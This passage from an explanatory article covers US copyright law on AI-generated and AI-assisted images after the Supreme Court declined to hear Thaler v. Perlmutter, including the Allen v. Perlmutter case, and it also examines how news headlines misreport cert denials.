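| Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin | Seventh Circuit | *Kelley* (2011): a living garden cannot have copyright |
| Colorado and five other states | Tenth Circuit | *Meshwerks* (2008): exact digital models of cars are not original; nothing on non-human authors |

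A California judge would probably have to apply *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, whatever they thought of *Thaler*. In *Urantia*, the case about the book attributed to celestial beings, the Ninth Circuit required some human creativity and found it. A lawyer could argue that the requirement was only an aside, since the foundation that published the book would have won without it. But if a Ninth Circuit panel has carefully decided an issue relevant to the outcome, later judges in the circuit generally have to follow that decision, even if the outcome did not strictly depend on it.

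*Naruto v. Slater*, the monkey case, is easier to misread. The Ninth Circuit decided that the Copyright Act does not let animals sue, which lawyers call a question of *standing*. It did not decide who, if anyone, was the author of the monkey's photographs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a Colorado case, lists *Naruto* among decisions that refused "to extend copyright protection to non-human authors", but a later passage correctly describes it as being about the monkey's ability to sue.

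In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, an artist sued after the park authority cut back a wildflower garden he had planted. Nobody doubted that he had designed it. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him because nature determined most of the garden's form and the garden kept changing, while copyright requires some stable form. The court also said that authors must be human, but the facts are closer to an AI-assisted work than to Thaler's picture, since a person made the plan and something else produced most of the detail.

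### What the Supreme Court has held

People arguing about AI and authorship often cite three Supreme Court decisions. None of them concerned a work made entirely by AI, nor did *Urantia*, *Kelley* or *Naruto*.

In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs. The Court held that Congress could protect at least those that represent the photographer's "original intellectual conceptions", and found enough evidence of such conceptions in how Sarony had composed the portrait. It described an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". According to Bomboy, the Copyright Office's manual cites the decision as limiting authorship to human beings. The Court's language supports that reading, but the justices did not have to decide whether an author must be human, because the only candidate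 for author was a man.

*Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), or *CCNV*, began when a charity for homeless people commissioned a sculpture and later fell out with the sculptor over who owned the copyright. The Court held that the sculptor was not the charity's employee, so the charity was not the author under the work-made-for-hire rule. It left the question of joint authorship to a lower court. The Court wrote that the author is generally "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The word "person" slightly supports the Copyright Office's position, but the Court was distinguishing a sculptor from his client, not people from machines. The definition matters more to people who write prompts, because the Office compares them to the client.

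In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Court ruled that an alphabetical list of names and numbers lacked even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, and that the company's effort in compiling it made no difference. People who use image generators often cite *Feist* for how little creativity it requires. The Copyright Office cites it to show that effort does not count and that copyright covers only the parts of a work that come from its author.

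### What the Copyright Office will do

The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and applies the same policy in every state, so it will refuse to register a work made entirely by AI wherever the applicant lives. Its policy on AI-assisted works goes well beyond what the D.C. Circuit decided.

The U.S. Copyright Office set out that policy in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, two months before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Office had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of which discussed what copyright should cover. The vast majority of commenters agreed that copyright does not cover material made wholly by AI, but they disagreed about how much a person has to contribute.

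The Office concluded that people do not lose copyright in what they create by using AI as a tool, but that they need enough control over the "expressive elements" of the result. In a picture, these are the particular shapes, colours and composition, not the idea behind it. The Office decides each case on its facts, but it thinks that prompts alone do not give enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

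Because of that qualification, the answer may be different for newer tools. In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that AI models released in early 2025 offer some ability to edit a picture step by step in plain English. It said that the Colorado case, which is about a picture from 2022, did not concern those models.

#### Selecting and editing

A person can still have copyright in their own work within an AI-generated picture, such as a drawing they fed into the system that remains visible in the result. Creative editing or arrangement of AI-generated material can also qualify.

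The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how the Office divides a work. It first registered the whole comic, then learned that Kristina Kashtanova had generated the images with Midjourney, using what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office replaced the certificate with one that covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the AI-generated images. It accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual images could also qualify for protection.

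A single image can qualify too. PC Gamer mentions one that the creator of the image generator Invoke registered in 2025. The creator, Kent Keirsey, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by repeatedly choosing areas of the image and generating new material for them. The Copyright Office registered his selection and arrangement of the parts. It does not treat choosing one complete picture from several as authorship in the same way.

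Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work and exclude it from their claim. A brief statement is enough. PC Gamer calls this "more or less" an honour system, because it is hard to prove that an image came from AI. But a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it.

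#### How much weight courts give the Office

For 40 years, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still find the Copyright Office's view of what makes someone an author convincing, but they need not accept it.

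According to the U.S. Copyright Office, *Loper Bright* makes little difference when a court is reviewing how the Office applied a settled rule to the facts. In such cases, courts should uphold the Office's factual findings if a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence. The Tenth Circuit calls this kind of review "very deferential to the agency".

It is hard to decide which parts of a Copyright Office refusal are factual. How Midjourney responds to a prompt is a question of fact, on which the Office deserves some deference. How much control a person needs to be an author is a question about the Copyright Act, which a judge must answer independently. A finding that someone's prompts did not give them enough control combines both questions, so the outcome may depend on how the judge separates them.

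Even if courts don't defer to the Copyright Office, its refusal to register a work has practical consequences. The applicant has no certificate to use as evidence, and challenging the refusal means suing a federal agency. Few people who make a picture will have the money or patience to do that, so most refusals will stand.

### A challenge from Colorado

*Allen v. Perlmutter* shows that an applicant can challenge the Copyright Office outside Washington. It also concerns whether someone who writes prompts can be the author of the result, the question *Thaler* left open.

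Jason Allen's picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. To make it, he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four images, and he could pick one and ask for variations. Once he had an image he liked, he retouched it in Photoshop and used two programs to increase its resolution.

Allen applied to register the picture that September, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned from national news coverage that he had used it and asked for his prompts. He described them in general terms but would not disclose the wording, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. An examiner offered to consider registering his own changes if he excluded the AI-generated image, but he refused. The Office rejected the application in December 2022 and denied his two requests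 for reconsideration, the second in September 2023. A year later he sued in the federal court in Denver.

#### The arguments

On 25 August 2025, Allen asked the judge, William Martínez, to decide the case without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) describes his motion in detail. Allen argued that Sarony had also used a machine. He also argued that *Feist* requires only a little creativity, and that his hundreds of revisions easily met that requirement. He accused the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods" and said unplanned results are a normal part of making art.

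The U.S. Copyright Office responded on 16 January 2026 and asked the judge to rule in its favour. It accepted that the picture was creative but denied that Allen had created most of it. It argued that his prompts were ideas, which Midjourney turned into a picture much as a painter carries out a client's wishes. It cited a case about a woman who had told programmers what her employer's software should do. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author, because she had described the result without writing any code.

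The Office backed this up with examples from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different green owls. Midjourney warned in its guide that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. The Office argued that if the same words can lead to such different pictures, the person who typed them did not decide what the picture would look like.

These examples are good evidence about a single prompt but weaker about a series of 624 prompts. The Office answered that nothing in the record suggests Allen's earlier prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each complete image. This answer is hard to reconcile with Midjourney's variations feature, which the Office itself describes as producing new images similar to the one the user chose. Allen could also have learned from each result and changed his wording.

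Allen also relied on a 1951 decision about engravings copied from old paintings. The judges suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accidental result as his own. The Office replied that the slip would still be the engraver's own work, whereas Allen wanted to adopt something Midjourney had made. This seems the better reading of the engraving case, but it assumes that the image was Midjourney's work rather than Allen's, which is the main point in dispute.

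In Colorado, each side can use *Meshwerks*, in which Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, wrote that courts deciding whether a work is original should "look only at the final product, not the process". The Office cites this to argue that Allen's effort is irrelevant. Allen could answer that the Office should then stop examining how he made the picture. But *Meshwerks* was about originality, and a court can hardly decide *who* made a work without looking at how it was made.

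Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts may hurt his case most. Martínez has only the Office's record, so he cannot compare the prompts with the picture. He could rule against Allen for that reason without deciding whether detailed prompts can ever be enough for copyright.

#### What a ruling would change

*Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a page about the case by the law firm McBrayer, reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and predicted a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The docket, No. 1:24-cv-02665, will show any later decision.

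A win for Allen might not get him a certificate. The Office argues that the court could order it to reconsider the application but not to register the picture. A ruling by Martínez also would not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, because trial court decisions are only persuasive authority. If the losing side appealed, the Tenth Circuit's decision would bind federal courts in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming.

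Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that another applicant, Ankit Sahni, filed *Suryast U.S. Enterprises v. Perlmutter* in Los Angeles, California, on 8 May 2026. Sahni had given an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and asked for it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, so his case may test how much copyright a person keeps in their own image after AI has transformed it.

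### How lawyers have used the decision

Lawyers often cite *Thaler* in courts that do not have to follow it. The government's brief in *Allen* quotes it repeatedly to show that copyright requires a human author. Citing *Thaler* as persuasive authority is legitimate, but the decision supports only part of the government's case, because Allen names himself as the author.

Lawyers also cite the decision in disputes about other subjects. In August 2026, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, and two other industry groups cited it in a brief to a federal court in San Francisco, in a case about training language models on books. The brief shows that their lawyers thought the decision was useful, but it doesn't show that a judge agreed.

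Commentary can also make a case look more closely related to *Thaler* than it is. Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For* discusses a case in which a defendant who had copied someone's work argued that AI could have made that work. The court rejected this defence because accepting it would have left protection only for works that no human or machine could recreate. The article mentions *Thaler* to contrast the two issues, but a reader who saw both cases discussed together could wrongly assume that the court had applied the D.C. Circuit's decision.

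To find out how courts have used *Thaler*, a reader can search for its citation, "130 F.4th 1039", on a free site such as CourtListener or Google Scholar. The results may include briefs as well as rulings, so it is important to check whether a judge wrote the document. If so, it also matters where the court is and whether anyone in the case claimed to be a human author. A judge in Texas who cites *Thaler* has chosen to agree with it, and one who cites it in a case like Allen's may only be explaining why it does not settle the matter.

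### What Congress could change

Congress could amend the Copyright Act, for example to give some protection to the person who arranged for a machine to make a picture, as British law does. An amendment would apply nationwide, though someone might challenge it under the Constitution.

The U.S. Copyright Office advised in January 2025 that the law did not need to change. Some commenters had told it that protecting AI-generated material would encourage people to produce more works, while others feared that large amounts of such material would discourage human artists.

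In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028. According to Techdirt's *Copyright office* page, the bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and let the president appoint the Office's head, subject to Senate approval. A new head could change the policy on prompts without any change to the rules on authorship, but courts would still decide whether the new policy complied with the Copyright Act.

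### Four examples

These examples reuse the invented pictures from earlier. Anna left an image generator running overnight and claims no contribution of her own, while Carla repainted most of an AI-generated lighthouse by hand.

#### An AI-only image in Washington

Anna applies to register her picture, and the Copyright Office refuses. She asks it twice to reconsider, is refused both times, and sues in Washington. The trial judge must follow *Thaler* and rule against her, and so must a panel of the D.C. Circuit if she appeals. She can win in court only if the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court changes the rule.

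She can't improve her chances by telling the judge that she actually wrote detailed prompts, because the court would hold her to what she told the Office, as it did with Thaler. She would do better to file a new application that accurately describes what she did.

#### The same image in Colorado

If Anna lives in Denver, she can sue there instead. A judge there would not have to follow *Thaler*, and the Tenth Circuit has not decided whether an author must be human. The judge would therefore have to interpret the Copyright Act independently, with help from the Supreme Court's older cases and the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

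Anna would probably still lose. The Copyright Act's provisions about authors' lives, heirs and signatures also apply in Colorado, and she has no appeals court decision on her side. If she did lose, an accurate headline would be that a Colorado judge had *agreed* with the D.C. Circuit. If she won and the Tenth Circuit affirmed, that would create the circuit split that Thaler's petition lacked.

#### The same image in a California infringement suit

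Now suppose a shop in Los Angeles prints Anna's lighthouse on T-shirts without her permission. Anna can sue the shop despite the Office's refusal, as long as she notifies the Office, which may then join the case to defend its decision.

The judge would not be reviewing the refusal, so the deference that the Office claims in Colorado would not apply. The shop would argue that there is no copyright to infringe. *Naruto* would not help the shop, because Anna is a person and can sue, but *Urantia* would, because it requires some human creativity and Anna says there was none. She would therefore probably lose under the Ninth Circuit's own precedent, with *Thaler* as extra support.

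A dispute in California shows another way the question can reach a court. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-generated character with a wooden body and a baseball bat. A French company, Mementum Lab, asked the makers of a popular video game to pay for using him. The makers sued instead, arguing that nobody owns the character because AI created him.

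The character's Indonesian creator made him in 15 minutes with seven prompts, so he is an AI-assisted work, unlike Anna's picture. *Thaler* does not decide whether seven prompts are enough for copyright, and the court may not either, because Mementum has not tried to register a US copyright and has countersued under trademark law, which protects brands.

#### An AI-assisted image at the Copyright Office

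Carla names herself as the author of her repainted lighthouse. On the application form, she claims the new painting and excludes the AI-generated image underneath. If her changes are creative enough, the Office should give her a certificate that covers what she painted, including the sky and the figures, but not the parts of the original that still show through.

If she insists on claiming the whole picture, the Office will probably refuse her application, as it did Allen's. She could then challenge the refusal in court or submit a new application that excludes the AI-generated image.

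## How to report a refusal accurately, and why newsrooms get it wrong

People mistook Supreme Court refusals for rulings long before Thaler went to court. An Ohio jury convicted Sam Sheppard of murder after a trial that the state's own supreme court compared to a "Roman holiday" for the news media, and in *Sheppard v. Ohio* (1956) the US Supreme Court refused to review the conviction. Frankfurter, who had explained at length what a refusal means in the Baltimore radio case six years earlier, repeated that this one did not imply approval of the decision below. In 1966 the Court heard a new challenge from Sheppard and held that he had not had a fair trial.

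Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg blamed the press more directly in February 1995. She told a legal audience that some reports made denials sound like rulings on the merits, according to *High Court Justice Chides News Media*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review. She also recalled that Justice Frankfurter had once urged newspapers to cover the Court at least as well as the World Series.

### What researchers have measured

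The most direct evidence comes from *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It?* (1994), by the political scientists Elliot Slotnick and Jennifer Segal. They examined all 41 stories that the television networks' evening news programmes ran in 1989–90 about the Court's decisions to take or refuse cases. They recorded each story's length and place in the programme, what the Court had done, how definitive its action was and how the network presented it.

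The networks did a creditable job of reporting that the Court had agreed to hear a case, but a much worse job of reporting denials. Slotnick and Segal found "extensive inaccuracies and ambiguities" in the coverage as a whole. This puzzled them because some of the stories were accurate, so the networks evidently could report a denial correctly.

The same newsrooms covered both grants and denials, which suggests that ignorance of the law doesn't fully explain the difference in coverage. A grant may be easier to report because the decision comes later, so a journalist can correctly say that the Court "will decide" something. A denial ends the case, and a journalist who covers it has to explain why it matters.

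Slotnick and Segal returned to the subject in *The Supreme Court Decided Today …*, a chapter of their 1998 book on television news and the Court. The chapter opens with Toni House, then the Court's public information officer, complaining about the CBS anchor Dan Rather. Whenever he said that the Court had "upheld" something that day, she told them, "I want to smack him." She thought he had been in the job long enough to know better.

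Researchers since the 1994 study have examined much more coverage, but they measured other things. In her dissertation, *High Court in Low Definition*, Matthias (2023) analysed television transcripts covering the Court's 1990 to 2018 terms. She followed each case from when the Court agreed to hear it, so her data exclude cases like Thaler's. She measured how much coverage the programmes gave a case, what form it took and how emotional the language was.

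*Hitting the "Bullseye" in Supreme Court Coverage* (Zilis, Wedeking and Denison, 2017) compared 1,075 online reports from 29 news outlets with the Supreme Court opinions they described, to see whether the reports were about as complex and as negative in tone as the opinions. That method can't work for an unexplained denial, because there is no opinion to compare with the news story.

The newest of these studies, Cota, Houston and colleagues' *Beyond the Front Page* (2026), counts stories about decisions and oral arguments but has no figures for denials. It shows that the big national newspapers now cover 30 to 50 decided cases a term, down from about 100 when the Court heard more cases. There is decent evidence that television handled denials badly around 1990, and there are plenty of examples since, but these studies can't show whether the error has become more or less common.

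### Three earlier headlines

Some of the best-known examples come from law professors' complaints. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Agrees*, Eugene Volokh objected to a 2008 Los Angeles Times headline, "Fantasy baseball leagues can use real players' names, Supreme Court agrees". The Court had only refused to hear an appeal from the players' side. The reporter, David Savage, correctly explained that the refusal set no precedent, but only in his last paragraph.

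In *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, Dorf nominated a Fox News headline in October 2009 as the most misleading of the new term: "Supreme Court Strikes Down Case From Man Claiming to Be Elvis Presley's Son". Courts strike down laws, not cases, and the Court had only declined to hear this one. Dorf doubted that any justice had spent more than a few seconds on it. Partly because the story appeared in the site's politics section, he also suspected Fox of using it to suggest that frivolous lawsuits were clogging the courts. That is possible, but the Elvis claim would probably have made the case news anyway.

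The third example involves a different kind of order. In June 2024 the Court accidentally posted a draft showing that it was about to dismiss an Idaho abortion case it had agreed to hear. CNN reported that the Court "Appears to Side with Biden Admin". Vikram Amar pointed out in *To All Journalists and Editors Who Write About the Supreme Court* (Verdict, 2024) that the administration had asked the justices to affirm a lower court's order against Idaho's abortion ban, and they had not done so.

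Amar was right about the law, though CNN had some excuse. The dismissal also ended a temporary Supreme Court order that had let Idaho enforce its ban in full, so the administration got much of what it wanted for the time being. CNN mistook that favorable result for the Court's agreement with the administration.

### The causes reporters give

For its *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, the WNYC Studios radio programme On the Media asked several Supreme Court reporters why coverage goes wrong. Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog described the basic error, saying that journalists frequently report that the Court "affirmed" or "upheld" a decision when it "did nothing of the sort".

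Nina Totenberg, who covers the Court for NPR, partly blamed people who alter a reporter's work. She described struggling to make a subtle point correct and understandable, only for an anchor, editor or headline writer to decide, "Oh I can fix that." Adam Liptak of the New York Times said the problem was mostly editors who don't follow the Court day to day, see something on the news wires and overestimate its importance. The programme advised its audience to consider skipping headlines and broadcast introductions.

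Volokh also stressed that headline writers, not reporters, write the headlines. This explains cases like his, where the article is more accurate than the headline. But reporters have an interest in blaming editors, and the explanation fits other cases less well. Rather made his errors on air. In March 2026, ArtDependence and PC Gamer both made the mistake in the text of their articles, though PC Gamer's headline was accurate.

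Newsrooms get refusals wrong partly because few journalists cover the Court full time. Greenhouse (2000), in *Journalists and the Supreme Court*, counted about two dozen print and television reporters with permanent credentials at the Court, compared with some 5,000 at Congress. Greenhouse, who had covered the Court for the New York Times, called it "an afterthought for many news organizations". The specialists read petitions in advance and know which refusals might make news, while other reporters are more likely to first learn of a case when the Court turns it down.

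An outlet without a specialist usually depends on another outlet's account. The Chicago Tribune, for example, gave up its permanent Court pass in 2011 and now uses Associated Press stories, according to Cota and colleagues. This need not cause errors if the original is good and the newspaper prints it unchanged. The risk comes when someone rewrites it, as No Film School did with The Verge's report on Thaler.

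The Court does little to help reporters. *The Courts in the Information Age*, a textbook chapter, quotes House's description of her press office, which "doesn't spin, it doesn't flap, it doesn't interpret". When the Court issued an opinion, her staff simply handed it to reporters. In a case like Thaler's there is no opinion, so a journalist who wants to know what the denial means has to ask someone else, often a lawyer for one of the parties.

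Newsrooms also have a commercial reason to exaggerate, since a refusal that settles nothing is hard to sell. Greenhouse thought refusals could still be highly newsworthy, sometimes because they end a case the public has followed for years. Liptak agreed that a few matter a great deal, citing the same-sex marriage appeals of 2014, but he didn't see why news organisations needed to send alerts about routine ones.

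Journalists can also blame lack of space. An opinion article on press coverage of the Court, Deseret News' *The Supreme Court was wrong. It must be evil* (2024), asked how anyone could fit all the legal questions in a case about homelessness into "a nine-word headline". Lack of space is a fair defence of headlines about a long opinion but a poor one for headlines about a denial, because "won't hear" takes only two words.

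### What a bad headline does to readers

Experiments suggest that an accurate article only partly corrects a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people articles whose headlines emphasised a secondary point instead of the main one. The headlines were not plainly false, but they affected what people remembered and inferred from the articles.

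Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes a second experiment, in which 47 students read invented crime reports. Each report had a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor, but the headline and first paragraph sometimes referred to a different person. The students generally preferred the victims and prosecutors, though the headline also influenced how they felt about the person in the photograph.

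These were small laboratory studies, and none used headlines about a court refusing a case. Still, they suggest that it is risky to rely on a correct explanation later in the article, like the one in Savage's last paragraph.

Later experiments tested misinformation that a story implies without stating. In Rich and Zaragoza's *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, some participants read a story that named a man as a suspect in a crime, while others read a version that only hinted at his guilt. The correction that followed reduced both groups' reliance on the false information, but it was much less effective for those who had read the hint.

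According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, the same thing happened in a second experiment with a stronger correction, which pointed to evidence against someone else. Rich and Zaragoza tentatively suggest that people who read a hint have to work out the conclusion themselves, which fixes it more firmly in their minds.

If that applies to legal news, a headline such as "AI art can't be copyrighted after Supreme Court declines" may be harder to correct than one that says the Court ruled, because readers of the first have to infer the link between the refusal and the rule. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments read about a court.

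Many people never open the article. "Sharing without clicking on news in social media" (Sundar et al., Nature Human Behaviour, 2024) analysed more than 35 million Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that about three quarters of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. Some of them may have read about the subject elsewhere, and Facebook users in 2020 may not resemble X users in 2026. But a figure that high means that a headline has to be accurate on its own.

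### Choosing the verb

A headline about a denial should make clear that the Court chose not to hear the case and, if there is room, which court's decision remains in force. Some common wordings do this better than others.

| Wording | What it conveys | Use for a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| "declines to hear", "won't hear" | What the Court did | Yes |
| "leaves in place" | The effect on the lower court's decision | Yes, ideally together with "declines to hear" |
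| "lets stand" | The same effect, with a suggestion of permission | Only together with "declines to hear" |
| "rejects appeal" | That the appeal failed, but not whether the Court considered it | Only if the next line explains |
| "upholds", "affirms", "confirms" | That the justices agreed with the lower court | No |
| "rules" | That the justices answered the legal question | No |

"Lets stand" is the hardest phrase to judge. Dorf accepted that it is correct but objected to it because readers without legal training may think the justices considered the lower court's ruling and decided on the merits to leave it alone. He gave no evidence that readers do think this, but the experiments on implied misinformation make it plausible. "Leaves in place" has the same weakness, though perhaps to a lesser degree, since inaction can leave things in place.

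Dropping both phrases would be a mistake, because "declines to hear" alone doesn't tell readers what the law is now. A better answer to Dorf is to give the refusal first and then its effect. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press does this well in *Supreme Court declines to hear several media law appeals* (2002). Readers learn from the headline that the justices did not hear the cases, and from the line below it that "Lower court decisions will stand".

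"Rejects" is accurate if it means that the Court rejected a request to hear a case. The Virginian-Pilot's *High Court Begins Term by Rejecting All 1,626 Cases Before It* (1994) shows why nobody should treat such a rejection as a ruling. If it were one, the Court would have decided 1,626 cases in a morning without hearing arguments. Readers can probably tell from so large a number that the Court only declined to hear the cases, but when a headline mentions a single case, "rejects" could mean either a refusal to hear it or a ruling.

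"Upholds" is especially tempting when the rule under attack is the Supreme Court's own. On 29 June 2026, the Court declined to hear *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network*, a challenge to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which protects the press against defamation suits by public figures. Bomboy's (2026) headline, *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*, used the word "upheld", although his first sentence correctly called the decision a "refusal to hear" the challenge. *Sullivan* was still the law, but the justices had not reconsidered it and remain free to take the next challenge, so "left *Sullivan* in place" would have been safer.

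The subject of the sentence matters as much as the verb. "Ruled" is the right word for what the D.C. Circuit did in 2025, so a writer can keep it by naming that court. "AI art" should become "art made entirely by AI" or something similar, because Thaler claimed no human contribution when he applied. A short news report could therefore begin like this:

> The Supreme Court on Monday declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, who wanted to register the copyright in a picture he says his AI system made on its own. The refusal leaves in place a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that a copyrighted work must have a human author. That court did not decide how much a person who uses AI has to contribute.

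An editor could cut the last of its three sentences without making the others false. But if the headline is about AI art in general, that is the sentence many readers need most.

### Does the difference matter in practice?

An editor could answer that this is a lawyer's quibble. Thaler has lost, and the Copyright Office will refuse anyone else who tries to register a picture made entirely by a machine, just as it would if the Supreme Court had ruled against him. Someone who reads "Supreme Court rules AI art can't be copyrighted" and decides not to build a business on machine-made pictures has made a sensible decision for a slightly wrong reason. On this view, a short headline that leads readers to the right decision is better than a correct one that leaves them unsure how it affects them.

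This is a good argument for reporting the practical result, but not for attributing it to the Supreme Court. "Copyright Office still won't register AI-only art" is accurate, about as short, and gives readers the same practical information.

The wrong headline also misleads readers about later cases. If a judge in Denver upholds copyright in a work made entirely by AI, as the denial leaves judges there free to do, people who remember that headline will think the judge has defied the Supreme Court. If the justices then take the case and agree with the judge, the same people will think the Court has changed its mind.

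The practical argument is weakest for AI-assisted works because it depends on the result being much the same, which is true only for someone in Thaler's position. An illustrator who paints over an AI-generated background may well have a copyright in the painting. If a headline about "AI art" persuades her not to register it, she could lose some of the money she could otherwise recover from anyone who copies it later.

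### Four headlines rewritten

The headlines on the left appeared in 2026. Character counts include spaces and punctuation.

| Published | Characters | Rewritten | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights (ArtDependence) | 50 | U.S. Supreme Court won't hear AI authorship case | 48 |
| The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art (No Film School) | 38 | Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Art Case | 36 |
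| The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned (Webber) | 57 | Copyright Office Still Won't Register AI-Only Images | 52 |
| Why AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to the Supreme Court (Gadget Review) | 73 | Why AI-Only Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to a U.S. Appeals Court | 71 |

All four rewrites are slightly shorter than the originals, so lack of space can't explain these errors.

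The phrase "AI authorship case" in the first rewrite also corrects ArtDependence's mistake about who was supposed to own the copyright. The No Film School rewrite keeps the loose phrase "AI art", which is acceptable here because it identifies the subject of the case without implying anything about which pictures the law protects.

Webber was writing for marketers, who mainly needed to know the rule. The rewrite leaves out the Supreme Court, which had not made the rule. It also replaces "owned", since a person can own a print of a picture that has no copyright.

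The Gadget Review headline needed the smallest change. It leads readers to expect an explanation, but only the appeals court gave one. The headline would be accurate if it named that court and narrowed "AI-Generated" to "AI-Only".

### What "cert. denied" means in a citation

Lawyers have a compact way of recording a denial. A citation to Thaler's case might look like this:

*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039 (D.C. Cir. 2025), *cert. denied*, No. 25-449 (U.S. Mar. 2, 2026).

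The first part of the citation gives the location of the appeals court's opinion, which starts on page 1039 of volume 130 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series. The brackets give the court and the year of its decision. "Cert. denied" means that the Supreme Court refused to review that decision, and the docket number and date of the refusal follow.

For older cases, the last part of the citation normally gives a page in the *United States Reports*, the official volumes of the Supreme Court's decisions. The entry on that page can be very short. The one for *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1994), at 510 U.S. 1112, gives the parties, the case number and the date, followed by "Certiorari denied. Reported below: 3 F. 3d 656." The second sentence cites the appeals court's opinion, which contains the legal ruling.

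"Cert. denied" means that the losing side asked the Supreme Court for review and did not get it. The denial doesn't make the appeals court's decision binding on any more courts. In a 1989 opinion, for example, the D.C. Circuit cited a Ninth Circuit decision, *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC*, with "cert. denied" after it (459 U.S. 999), and then wrote that "the law of this circuit is emphatically to the contrary".

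The Bluebook, the main American guide to legal citation, tells lawyers to leave out a denial once the cited decision is two years old, unless the denial is particularly relevant. Under that rule, lawyers will normally drop "cert. denied" from citations of *Thaler* after March 2027. An affirmance stays in the citation however old it is. If the Supreme Court had upheld the decision against Thaler, lawyers would instead write "aff'd" and cite the Court's own opinion.
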